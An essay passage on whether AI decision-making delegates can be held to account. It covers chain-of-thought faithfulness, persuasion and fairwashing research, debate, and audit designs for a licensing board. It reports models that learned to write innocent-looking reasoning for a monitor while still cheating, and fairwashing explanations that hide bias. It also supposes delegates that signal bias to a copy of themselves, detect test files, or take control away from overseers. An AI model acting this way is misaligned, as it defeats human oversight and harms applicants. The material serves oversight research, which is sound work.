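The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when the model could not have reached the answer without it. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. Barez and colleagues accept that on hard tasks the text may be part of the computation. They cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who read models' reasoning and caught them cheating during training. It may be hard for a model to carry out an elaborate plan without writing some of it down.

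A model may need written steps to calculate someone's tax. But many official decisions, such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence, look more like the social task in the table, where reasoning added nothing to accuracy and the probe could predict almost every answer beforehand. Larger models reading long files may behave differently, but the length of their reasoning doesn't by itself show that they do.

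Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less informative about how it decided. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning and kept cheating.

### What models can report about themselves

A model can also answer questions about how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, as if looking up the total of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts handled the addition more exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model incorrectly said that it had added the digits and carried the one. Schools teach addition this way, and an outsider would probably have guessed the same, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the report was no evidence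 of self-knowledge.

Some models can report their internal states slightly better than an outsider could. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had inserted nothing. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have guessed it from the text.

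Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing self-knowledge about decisions, also in 2025. They trained models to choose between options such as flats by giving particular weights to features such as size, without telling the models the weights. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have been recalling them from a textbook, whereas the experts whom Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed might only have been doing that. But choosing a flat by a fixed formula is much simpler than deciding a disputed case, and a model that reports its weights correctly could still be wrong about why it refused a licence.

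### Rerunning and inspecting a model

When an official's account of his reasons is unreliable, a court must rely on his treatment of similar cases, his emails and changes in his story. With a model, an investigator can run the counterfactual test instead. Suppose the licensing board replaces its chair with a model. An investigator runs the critic's application 200 times with her newspaper article in the file and 200 times without it. The model refuses her 130 times with the article and 40 times without. The article raised the chance of refusal from 20% to 65%, whatever the chain of thought contains. The investigator can then add the missing safety report and test all four combinations of article and report, which would have been impossible with the chair.

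Barez and colleagues argue for demanding more of models than of people, partly because researchers can inspect a model's activations without wronging anyone, while courts can't look inside an official's head. They add that officials in important fields are cross-examined against documents, while users often accept a model's chain of thought without any such check.

To rerun the decision with one fact changed, the investigator must first think of the right fact, and a chain of thought that omits the article won't help. Changing only one fact is also hard. Removing the article shortens the file, and replacing an applicant's name may change her apparent sex or nationality.

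Refusal rates also can't show why the model refused a particular applicant. If it refuses 65% of the time with the article and 20% without it, the article was decisive in at least 45 of every 65 refusals, or about 69%. This would normally satisfy a civil court, but nobody can tell whether the model would have refused this applicant without the article. And if the article and the missing report would each have been enough for a refusal, testing the model with both, either one, and neither would reveal this, but not which of them produced the refusal.

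Looking inside the model might help with overdetermination, since it could show which fact the network was using. But overdetermination also occurs inside networks, which often have several routes to the same result. When researchers disable the route that produced an answer, another can take over and leave the answer unchanged. Probes have to learn from examples in which researchers already know what influenced the model, and even an accurate probe may rely on information the model didn't use. Methods that trace causes in more detail take a lot of resources and work poorly on the largest models. Altering activations may also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself.

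Both checks also depend on access. An applicant can't probe a model that she reaches only through the board's website, and the company that owns the model may refuse to let anyone else probe it. After replacing the model, even the board can't rerun a decision from last winter unless someone kept the old version and the file and instructions it received.

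## Persuasive justifications for arbitrary decisions

An applicant who can neither rerun nor inspect a model can judge its decision only by the reasons given for it. If those reasons convince her, she will probably conclude that the decision was sound. That conclusion follows only if unsound decisions are harder to justify convincingly than sound ones. This is usually true for human officials, because someone who has decided badly tends to have few good arguments. It may not be true for a system that can produce much better arguments than the people who review it.

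A decision counts as sound here if it is defensible and the decision-maker reached it on permissible grounds. The licensing chair's refusal was therefore unsound, although the safety report really was missing.

### How much a convincing case proves

Suppose a board makes 1,000 decisions, of which 700 are sound. Its staff can make a convincing case for 95% of the sound decisions (665) and 20% of the unsound ones (60). Before reading the staff's case for a decision, a reviewer should be 70% confident that the decision was sound. If the case convinces her, her confidence should rise to about 92%, because 665 of the 725 decisions with convincing cases are sound. If it doesn't, her confidence should change even more, falling to about 13%, because only 35 of the other 275 decisions are sound.

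Now suppose the board hands the writing to a system that can make a convincing case for 99% of sound decisions and 97% of unsound ones. That gives 693 and 291 convincing cases, so 70% of them are for sound decisions, the same share as among all decisions. How much the reviewer learns from a convincing case depends on the ratio between the two rates, which has fallen from 4.75 to 1.02. The system also defends sound decisions slightly better than the staff did, but that doesn't help her. If nobody tells her about the change, she will remain 92% confident in decisions with a convincing case, and will approve 291 unsound ones instead of 60.

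These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on the reviewer as well as the writer. The reviewer could demand a stronger case before approving anything, which would help if unsound decisions then failed more often than sound ones. A stricter standard makes little difference if the writer can meet almost any standard for either kind of decision. A language model that drafts reasons for whichever outcome a judge has chosen, as in Shenzhen, probably raises both rates, though nobody has measured by how much.

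### Three ways to reach a convincing case

A writer can choose which true facts to include. Suppose a model refuses to renew a care home's licence and cites two falls and a late fire inspection. Both claims are true, but the model leaves out that residents fall less often there than in any other home in the county. A reviewer who checks every statement in the refusal will find no errors.

The writer can also exploit an open question. The judge who favours landlords can do this in an opinion without stating anything false or omitting any fact.

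Finally, the writer can give a false argument whose flaw the reviewer can't detect. A model might justify approving a bridge design with 300 pages of calculations, one of which contains an error. An engineer would need a month to find the error, but the reviewer has only an afternoon.

| Check | Selected true reasons | Open question | Undetected false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying each stated fact | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer has the skill and time |
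| Hearing an opposed advocate | Catches it if the opponent has the whole file | Reveals that the question is open | Catches it if the opponent can find it and explain it |
| Requiring a machine-checkable proof | Misses it if the premises leave out the same facts | Misses it | Catches bad logic but not false premises |
| Applying the same argument to many cases | Catches it if similar files led to different decisions | Catches inconsistent answers | Misses it if the error recurs every time |

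Researchers mostly test models for outright falsehood. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide misleading output into fabrication, omission, and true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission and three touch on misleading framing. The landlord opinion fits none of these categories, since it need not mislead anyone about the facts or the law.

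### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade others, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of an online panel rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

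The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and they were still 4.1 points behind it. The last experiment compared the AI system with canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p.

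The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from quantity. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

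Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at accuracy in an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 people about 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. About 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

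However, the persuasive effect does not seem to have come from false claims. A model told to fabricate information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a fact-checker could remove every false claim and still leave much of the persuasive effect, because a model can fill a conversation with true claims that all support the same conclusion.

Neither study measures how often a convincing case can be made for an unsound decision, because policy proposals have no agreed right answer and the researchers could not sort them into sound and unsound. The results do show that models can argue effectively for a position someone else has picked. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

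The AI systems' influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this decline would not help an applicant whose reviewer decides the same day. Unlike the participants, reviewers usually read a document instead of conversing with its author, which gives them some protection. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A tribunal could therefore require written reasons and limit their length, although the AI system that the researchers slowed down still matched coached elite debaters.

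### Misleading explanations

Experiments on questions with known answers come closer to the reviewer's problem. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate the truth of headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could revise their ratings. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32.

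Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps because an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thought and so leaves less to change. Readers showed some resistance to bad arguments, believing a false headline 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support it. A more capable system would presumably produce such illogical explanations less often.

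The researchers vetted the explanations themselves, and they too may have been misled. In a sample item from their paper, the explanation classed as honest gives the colour of an aircraft's black box as black. The explanation classed as deceptive gives it as bright orange, which is correct.

Misleading explanations can persuade specialists too. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model whose rules openly used race and gender. They then generated an explanation that closely predicted the model's outputs but mentioned only acceptable factors, such as prior jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation instead of the real rules.

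The method works because other facts in a file can stand in for race. If everyone from one ethnic group lives north of a river and nobody else does, a rule against people who live north of the river produces the same decisions as a rule against the group. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every one of a model's decisions and still mislead people about whether to trust the model.

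### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for such explanations. They use the term for creating a false impression that a model is fair. Their program looks for a list of if-then rules that minimises this sum:

(1 − β) × mismatch + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

*Mismatch* is the share of the model's decisions that the rules fail to reproduce. *Unfairness* is the gap between two groups in how often the rules give them the favourable outcome. Raising β gives more weight to making the rules look fair, and λ penalises long lists. The program needs only the model's decisions, not access to its inner workings.

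One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found rules that matched 91% of the model's predictions but had a gap of about 6 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the program found rules with a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but they matched only 75% of its predictions.

Single decisions were much easier to explain away than decisions about a group, because an explanation had to fit only one decision instead of thousands. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest comparable cases revealed unequal treatment. For every one of them, the program found rules that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among those comparable cases.

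None of these experiments had expert reviewers judge the reasons for real decisions. The persuasion studies and Danry's experiment used paid survey participants, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's experts assessed a model built for the study. To estimate the two rates, researchers would need decisions already known to be sound or unsound and the best AI-written argument for each. They would also need judges or tribunal members to read those arguments under their usual time pressure. Assembling the decisions might be the hardest part, because experts would disagree about which ones were sound.

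### Opposed AI debaters

A persuasive advocate may be less of a problem when another argues the other side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that exposing a false argument would be easier than sustaining one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early results on debate depended on the set-up. In 2024 Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Another group found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The result from Khan and colleagues is encouraging for a reviewer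 with no time to read a long file, because she is in much the same position as their judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies to 507 human judges across five experiments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the arguments. With two debaters, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single advocate whom the judges could question, it went from 51% to 49%, no better than chance. If the single advocate defended true and false statements equally often, judges must have accepted its false statements about as often as its true ones. Their situation resembles that of the reviewer whose writer succeeds 99% and 97% of the time.

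The gain from debate is less certain than those percentages suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, perhaps by chance. With roughly a hundred people in each experiment, the nine-point difference between the final scores could also be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, judges who are right 58% of the time can raise confidence in a decision only from 70% to about 76%. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65% accuracy, which would raise it to about 81%. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this may have been due to chance.

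Larger differences in ability would probably make this problem worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. In all four, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability.

Debate seems to work best against selective arguments. An opponent who has read the care home's file will mention its low rate of falls, and the reviewer can easily understand the point. An error in a bridge calculation is harder to expose, because the opponent must find it and then explain it to someone who may not be able to follow either side's argument.

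Winning a debate doesn't make an outcome correct when law or values leave the answer open. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If a delegate favours landlords, a debate between two copies of it may therefore favour them too. Earlier research had also found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues made their debaters argue simultaneously.

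A good debate, like two opposed drafts of a judgment, at least shows that a question is open, so the reviewer can insist that a person or an elected body make the choice.

### Machine-checkable proof

Mathematicians can accept an argument from a source they don't trust if it comes as a formal proof. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before it, and eloquence has no effect on the result. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes shows that the theorem is true, even if the system that wrote it could have persuaded a professor of almost anything.

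A few official decisions are nearly as formal. If the law sets a pension by formula, a delegate could prove that the amount follows from the formula and the recorded earnings, and a clerk could check the proof in seconds. The clerk would still need to know that the earnings were recorded correctly and that the formal version of the rule meant the same as the statute. A proof could help with the bridge calculation in the same way, as long as the engineers measured the soil correctly.

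Proof gives much less protection against selection. The care home's licence depends on whether the home is safe on balance, so a proof that it should lose the licence would need a premise about how much two falls matter. Both sides of an open legal question can have valid proofs. For example, a delegate can prove that a tenancy has ended if it assumes that an email counts as written notice, and that the tenancy continues if it assumes the opposite. Formalising the argument does force the delegate to state the disputed premise, which readers might have missed in a fluent opinion.

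### The same argument across many cases

A reviewer can also ask the delegate to state its argument as a rule and apply that rule to many other files, including some where it would favour the other side. If the delegate argues that two falls and a late inspection are enough to close one care home, she can look for homes with the same record that kept their licences.

The rule has to be short for this to work. Suppose each file records 20 yes-or-no facts and no two files are identical. A rule of unlimited length can fit any set of decisions by listing exceptions. If the rule may use only three of the 20 facts, there are 1,140 ways to choose the facts and 256 possible rules for each choice, which gives at most 291,840 rules. Forty coin tosses can come out in about 1.1 trillion ways. So if the delegate had decided 40 cases by coin toss, the chance that even one of these short rules would fit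 all the decisions would be below one in three million.

This is a strong test for arbitrary decisions, and it doesn't require the reviewer to argue as well as the delegate. It is weaker against a delegate that consistently follows a bad rule and states a better-looking one. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted misleading explanations to models trained on four datasets. Explanations that looked less than half as unfair as the models still matched more than 81% of the models' decisions on one dataset and more than 90% on the others. They matched decisions on new cases about as well as on the cases used to fit them. Explanations not adjusted to look fair were only slightly more accurate, so an imperfect match is not evidence of manipulation.

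The reviewer is better off treating the stated rule as binding. If it matches 92% of the delegate's decisions, the delegate has broken its own rule in the other 8%, and she can demand a further reason or a reversal in each of those cases. She would still miss a rule that fits perfectly because one fact stands in for another, like the rule about the north side of the river. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

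This check helps more than debate or proof on open questions, because it can stop a delegate from answering a question differently for critics of the board than for everyone else. But two opposite rules can both pass the check, such as excusing every landlord from repairing boilers and excusing none. Someone still has to decide which rule is better, and the delegate could argue persuasively for either.

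## What a superhuman delegate could supply

How much a delegate should have to explain depends partly on how much authority people have given it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises several kinds of powerful AI system that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts on its own, possibly to pursue long-range objectives. The guide points out that an AI system doing an ordinary office job by itself would count as a sovereign.

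If the licensing board used an oracle, the chair could ask whether a file met the rules and then decide for himself. He would mainly need a justifying reason he could check. A genie told to clear the backlog by Friday would choose its own method, so the board would also need to know how it had understood the command, since it might refuse every file with a gap. A sovereign would run the board for years, and its motives would affect applicants without any human decision in between. Hundreds of defensible refusals could serve an aim nobody had approved, so people would have much more need to know its operative reasons.

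These divisions are not firm. Bostrom thinks there is little difference between genies and sovereigns, and an oracle in effect runs the board if the chair always accepts its answers.

Bostrom also suggests that a genie or sovereign could describe its actions before taking them. *Superintelligence 15* expresses doubt that this would help much if the system had misunderstood what people value. The system would have to summarise a great deal, and people would probably notice a disastrous detail only if the system pointed it out, which it would have no reason to do if it did not know the detail mattered.

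### The argument that only justification would survive

Stated reasons have the same weakness as previews, and a pessimist might argue as follows:

1. A superhuman delegate can produce a justification for almost any decision.
2. The true causal explanation of its decision may be too large, or too foreign to human concepts, for a person to follow.
3. Any account short enough to follow must leave causes out.
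4. Duties to give reasons would therefore secure only justification.

The persuasion experiments make it plausible that a delegate could argue well for almost anything, but a convincing argument is not always a justifying reason. If the applicant has enclosed her report and met every other condition, nothing counts in favour of refusing her, so the delegate would have to invent a ground or exploit a vague rule. It would have far more room to do this under a requirement that she be a "fit and proper person" than under a list of twelve documents. Justifying a whole year's decisions consistently is also much harder than justifying one.

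Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave an example in 2022 of a causal explanation that nobody could follow. They imagined a system that detects dogs in pictures using 1,200 values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each the colour of a pixel. One of the factors that decide its answer might be x₁⁷ × 1/x₂³ × x₄ × ∛x₅, which matches no human concept. A licensing delegate might similarly rely on some combination of an applicant's postcode, typeface and time of submission.

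However, a particular question about an enormous process can have a short answer. Nobody can follow what the chair's brain cells were doing, but "he refused her because of the article" is still a true explanation. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she has overspent and is saving for a home. A list of her brain states wouldn't help a friend who wondered why she wasn't coming.

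This reply works only if the delegate's factors correspond to ordinary concepts. If they resemble the dog formula, a short sentence about a missing report would be false. The board could reject the decision for that reason, since its rules permit only certain grounds and nobody can show that an inexpressible factor is one of them. But this policy would also exclude some good judgments, such as the experienced fire inspector's feeling that a building was unsafe.

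*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) quotes Cynthia Rudin's point that an explanation matching everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A shorter explanation must therefore leave something out. Human explanations do too. The chair's would probably omit the colleague who left the article on his desk, and the applicant would lose little by that. An omission matters when it removes the cause she is asking about. Even a very short summary can keep that cause, since she might only want to know whether her article made a difference.

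People can also test a summary by checking how well it predicts decisions. John Zerilli has proposed that explanations of AI decisions should predict a system's outputs at least as accurately as officials' explanations predict the officials' decisions. Peters shows how a false explanation could do fairly well on this test. If age and ethnicity are correlated in criminal records, an explanation that cites age may often correctly predict the decisions of a system that uses ethnicity instead.

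Suppose a delegate receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people who have criticised the board, and refuses all 100 critics and nobody else. In its summary, it claims to refuse applications made on paper forms. Of the critics, 90 used paper, as did 60 of the other applicants. The summary therefore predicts 930 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, although the type of form affected none of them. It is wrong about all 70 applicants for whom the two explanations predict different outcomes, namely the ten critics who applied online and the 60 non-critics who used paper. A reviewer should therefore concentrate on such cases, and can invent more if there are too few, but she can look for them only if she already suspects that criticism matters.

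The pessimist's conclusion follows only if a written statement alone satisfies the duty. European data protection law already requires companies to describe the procedure an automated system actually applied, and legislators could also require a delegate's operator to keep records and rerun decisions. In another respect, the conclusion is too optimistic, because if the delegate gives a false argument whose flaw no reviewer can find, the duty hasn't secured even a justification.

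### Whether a delegate has reasons or only causes

On Davidson's account, a delegate without beliefs or favourable attitudes would have no operative reasons, and its refusals would have only causes.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models do not choose what they write. A model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and usually picks one partly at random. Reasoning models may compare several lines of argument, but he holds that they too do not choose, because they select one by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score, without recognising it as a reason. He also compares a model to a thermometer, whose reading means something only to the people who use it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is therefore malfunctioning, not mistaken, and he thinks a model's text likewise gets its meaning from people. On his view,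 responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test for free will that a machine could pass. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must also have alternatives to choose from, and those states must be the causes that make the difference to what it does. List would credit a system with these capacities if doing so explained its behaviour well. He doesn't think its mechanical parts count against it, because people consist of mindless cells. He leaves open whether any current system passes, but one that did would have operative reasons in much the same way as the chair.

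Other accounts are more permissive. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have both. It allows that a theory might exclude them because their internal workings differ so much from people's. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an agent needs to be only weakly responsive to reasons, and that current models arguably are.

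*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

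The definition also covers an agent with several reasons, none sufficient alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to reduce her tax bill, but would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make keeping the money as good as giving it away. That set contains all three benefits but not the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

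The licence applicant can complain before philosophers settle this dispute. If her criticism of the board made a refusal more likely, the delegate treated her worse for it, whether or not the delegate had anything like a grudge. But she needs to know whether the delegate responded to what she wrote, because a long article might have changed the result merely by making the file longer. To test this, an investigator could substitute an equally long article praising the board. If the refusal rate stayed high, the criticism was probably not what mattered.

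### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Officials rarely have to prove what motivated their decisions, so it may seem inconsistent to demand this of a delegate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They recommend explaining both human and machine decisions from what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which treats behaviour as the product of beliefs and desires and ignores the underlying machinery. For example, a car insurer's system might report that a driver's night-time trips raised its estimate of her risk and that her years of experience lowered it. In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

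According to Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues also think that people mistakenly believe they understand how others decide, and that this is why they place stricter demands on algorithms. An article on Verfassungsblog gives public bodies a further reason to keep the existing human standard: the agency remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language.

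Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines in some cases. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing. But investigators also needed to know that its design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Engineers can change a system's design much more easily than anyone can change a brain, which Günther and Kasirzadeh think gives people more responsibility for what the system does. They add that something like the dog formula may have no true explanation in terms of beliefs.

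Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that it would not be enough for machines to be as transparent as humans. On Hill's account, the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe. AI systems differ more in their training and goals, and plausible reasons could disguise processes that people would find alarming. Hill may be too generous to humans, whose hidden processes have produced plenty of cruelty, but reviewers have long experience with those processes.

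This experience is particularly useful for judging motive. Someone who suspects the chair can check for a grudge, a bribe, a prejudice or a friend in the same trade. A delegate might have a motive that nobody would think to check for. For instance, if its developers had rewarded it for keeping complaints low, it might refuse people who write well because they are more likely to complain later.

A superhuman delegate has no savings, rivals or career to protect. Zerilli and colleagues similarly think people need sanctions because human motives can lead them astray. But a model trained on the chair's past decisions could learn to refuse critics without sharing his resentment, and the applicant would be no better off.

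American courts protect officials from questioning about their motives partly out of respect for their office. Such questioning is also slow, intrusive and not very reliable. These reasons hardly apply to running a copy of a model a few hundred times. Even someone who thinks people and machines owe the same explanations in principle could therefore require more of the delegate in practice. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, which many would expect of a superhuman delegate.

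It seems better to test more strictly whether forbidden considerations affected the decision than to require an explanation of everything the delegate computed. The applicant has a strong claim to know whether the board punished her for criticising it, but she would gain almost nothing from a list of the values the model computed internally.

### Four designs for a licensing delegate

Suppose a delegate has replaced the board, and nobody reviews the delegate's individual decisions. An applicant has criticised the board in a newspaper and has also forgotten her safety report. The delegate refuses her application and gives the forgotten report as its reason.

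The delegate's designers could have made it commit to its reasons before deciding. A timestamp showing that the reasons came first would prove little, since researchers have predicted some models' answers before the models began reasoning. In a stricter version, one copy of the delegate reads the file and writes a memo, and a second copy decides from the memo and the licensing rules alone. The stated reasons would then be enough to produce the decision, because the second copy would have no other information about the applicant. But the first copy could still write the bias into the memo. It might write "report missing" about critics and "report to follow" about everyone else, or choose wording that the second copy, being the same model, would recognise as a signal to refuse.

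Another design publishes the reason for each refusal as a rule and blocks any later decision that breaks it. Peters argues that people similarly tend to act on the reasons they have given, partly because others criticise them if they don't. In one experiment he cites, researchers misled people about which political view they had expressed. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view attributed to them. Peters points out that a separate program that explains an AI system's decisions has no such effect on the system, so the board would have to enforce the rules itself.

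Under this design, the delegate could not refuse the critic for a missing report and then only send a letter to others who left theirs out. She would know which ground governs later cases, though not what had caused her own refusal. An able delegate could also look for a rule that happens to exclude her. Suppose it has 200 respectable rules available, each of which would exclude a different random 5% of applicants. The chance that none of them excludes a particular critic is less than one in 28,000, so the delegate can almost certainly refuse her if it is willing to refuse about 5% of other applicants too. If it wants to refuse three critics with a single rule, the chance that any of the 200 excludes all three is only about 2.5%. Binding rules therefore protect a group of critics much better than they protect one.

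A third possibility is to rerun the application without the newspaper article. If the delegate refuses her in 65% of runs with the article and 20% without it, as in the earlier example, some doubt remains about what decided her own case. The board could remove most of that doubt by running every file 101 times and following the majority decision. It would then refuse her about 99.9% of the time with the article and almost never without it.

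Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a further test. An investigator could rerun the case, adding that the applicant has given up journalism for good. If the delegate became just as willing to grant the licence as to refuse it, it had probably refused her to keep her quiet. If it still refused, silencing her was probably not the aim, though her article might still have caused the refusal. However, the result of such a behavioural test is guaranteed to match the agent's own aims only if the agent reliably finds the best action in changed circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains by it.

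Rerunning the decision with the article deleted from the file could fail because the delegate may remember the article from reading the newspapers or from dealing with the applicant before. A sufficiently capable delegate might also recognise that an application was a test and treat it fairly for that reason. The investigator would need to restore an earlier copy of the system and make the test files indistinguishable from real ones, which may be difficult if the delegate is better at spotting fakes than people are at making them.

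Finally, a separate system could write the reasons. If it sees only the file and the outcome, it can supply a justification, as the court's language model does in Shenzhen. It may be more useful if it can report finding no permitted ground, since that would restore the protection judges have when an opinion "won't write". If it can also query the delegate, it can estimate causes by changing one fact at a time and observing the results. Peters describes a program called LIME that fits a simple model to such results and lists the factors that seem to matter most. For a medical system, it might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as grounds for diagnosing flu.

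The separate writer has no motive of its own to hide the delegate's grudge, but it may cite a respectable factor that happens to accompany the real one. Peters thinks letting the writer control the delegate would defeat the purpose of using a more complex system, because the explanation would then be all anyone needed. That seems too strong, since a rule against refusing complete files would constrain the delegate and still leave it many difficult decisions.

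The table compares how well the four designs would, under three practices, reveal the real cause of the decision to refuse the applicant, assuming the delegate does not recognise when it is being tested.

| What the delegate does | Reasons fixed first | Binding rules | Rerun without the article | Separate writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses critics, but only if their files are incomplete | Misses it if the memo mentions only the report | Suggests it when the delegate tries to spare someone else who forgot the report | Reveals it | Misses it if the writer sees only the file and outcome |
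| Refuses critics, and also refuses all incomplete files | Misses it | Misses it until a critic sends a complete file | Misses it unless the investigator also adds the report | Misses it |
| Refuses people who write well if their files are incomplete | Misses it if the memo mentions only the report | Suggests it when the delegate tries to spare a poor writer | May miss it, because her application is also well written | Misses it unless the writer thinks to vary the prose |

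Binding rules and reruns work best together, because reviewers can use a rerun to expose a motive they already suspect, and a broken rule can alert them to one that nobody had thought of. Both depend on people outside the delegate's control who can keep old copies of the system, choose the test files and reverse its decisions. An oracle would leave those powers with the board, but a sovereign that managed the board's computers and records might be able to take them away.
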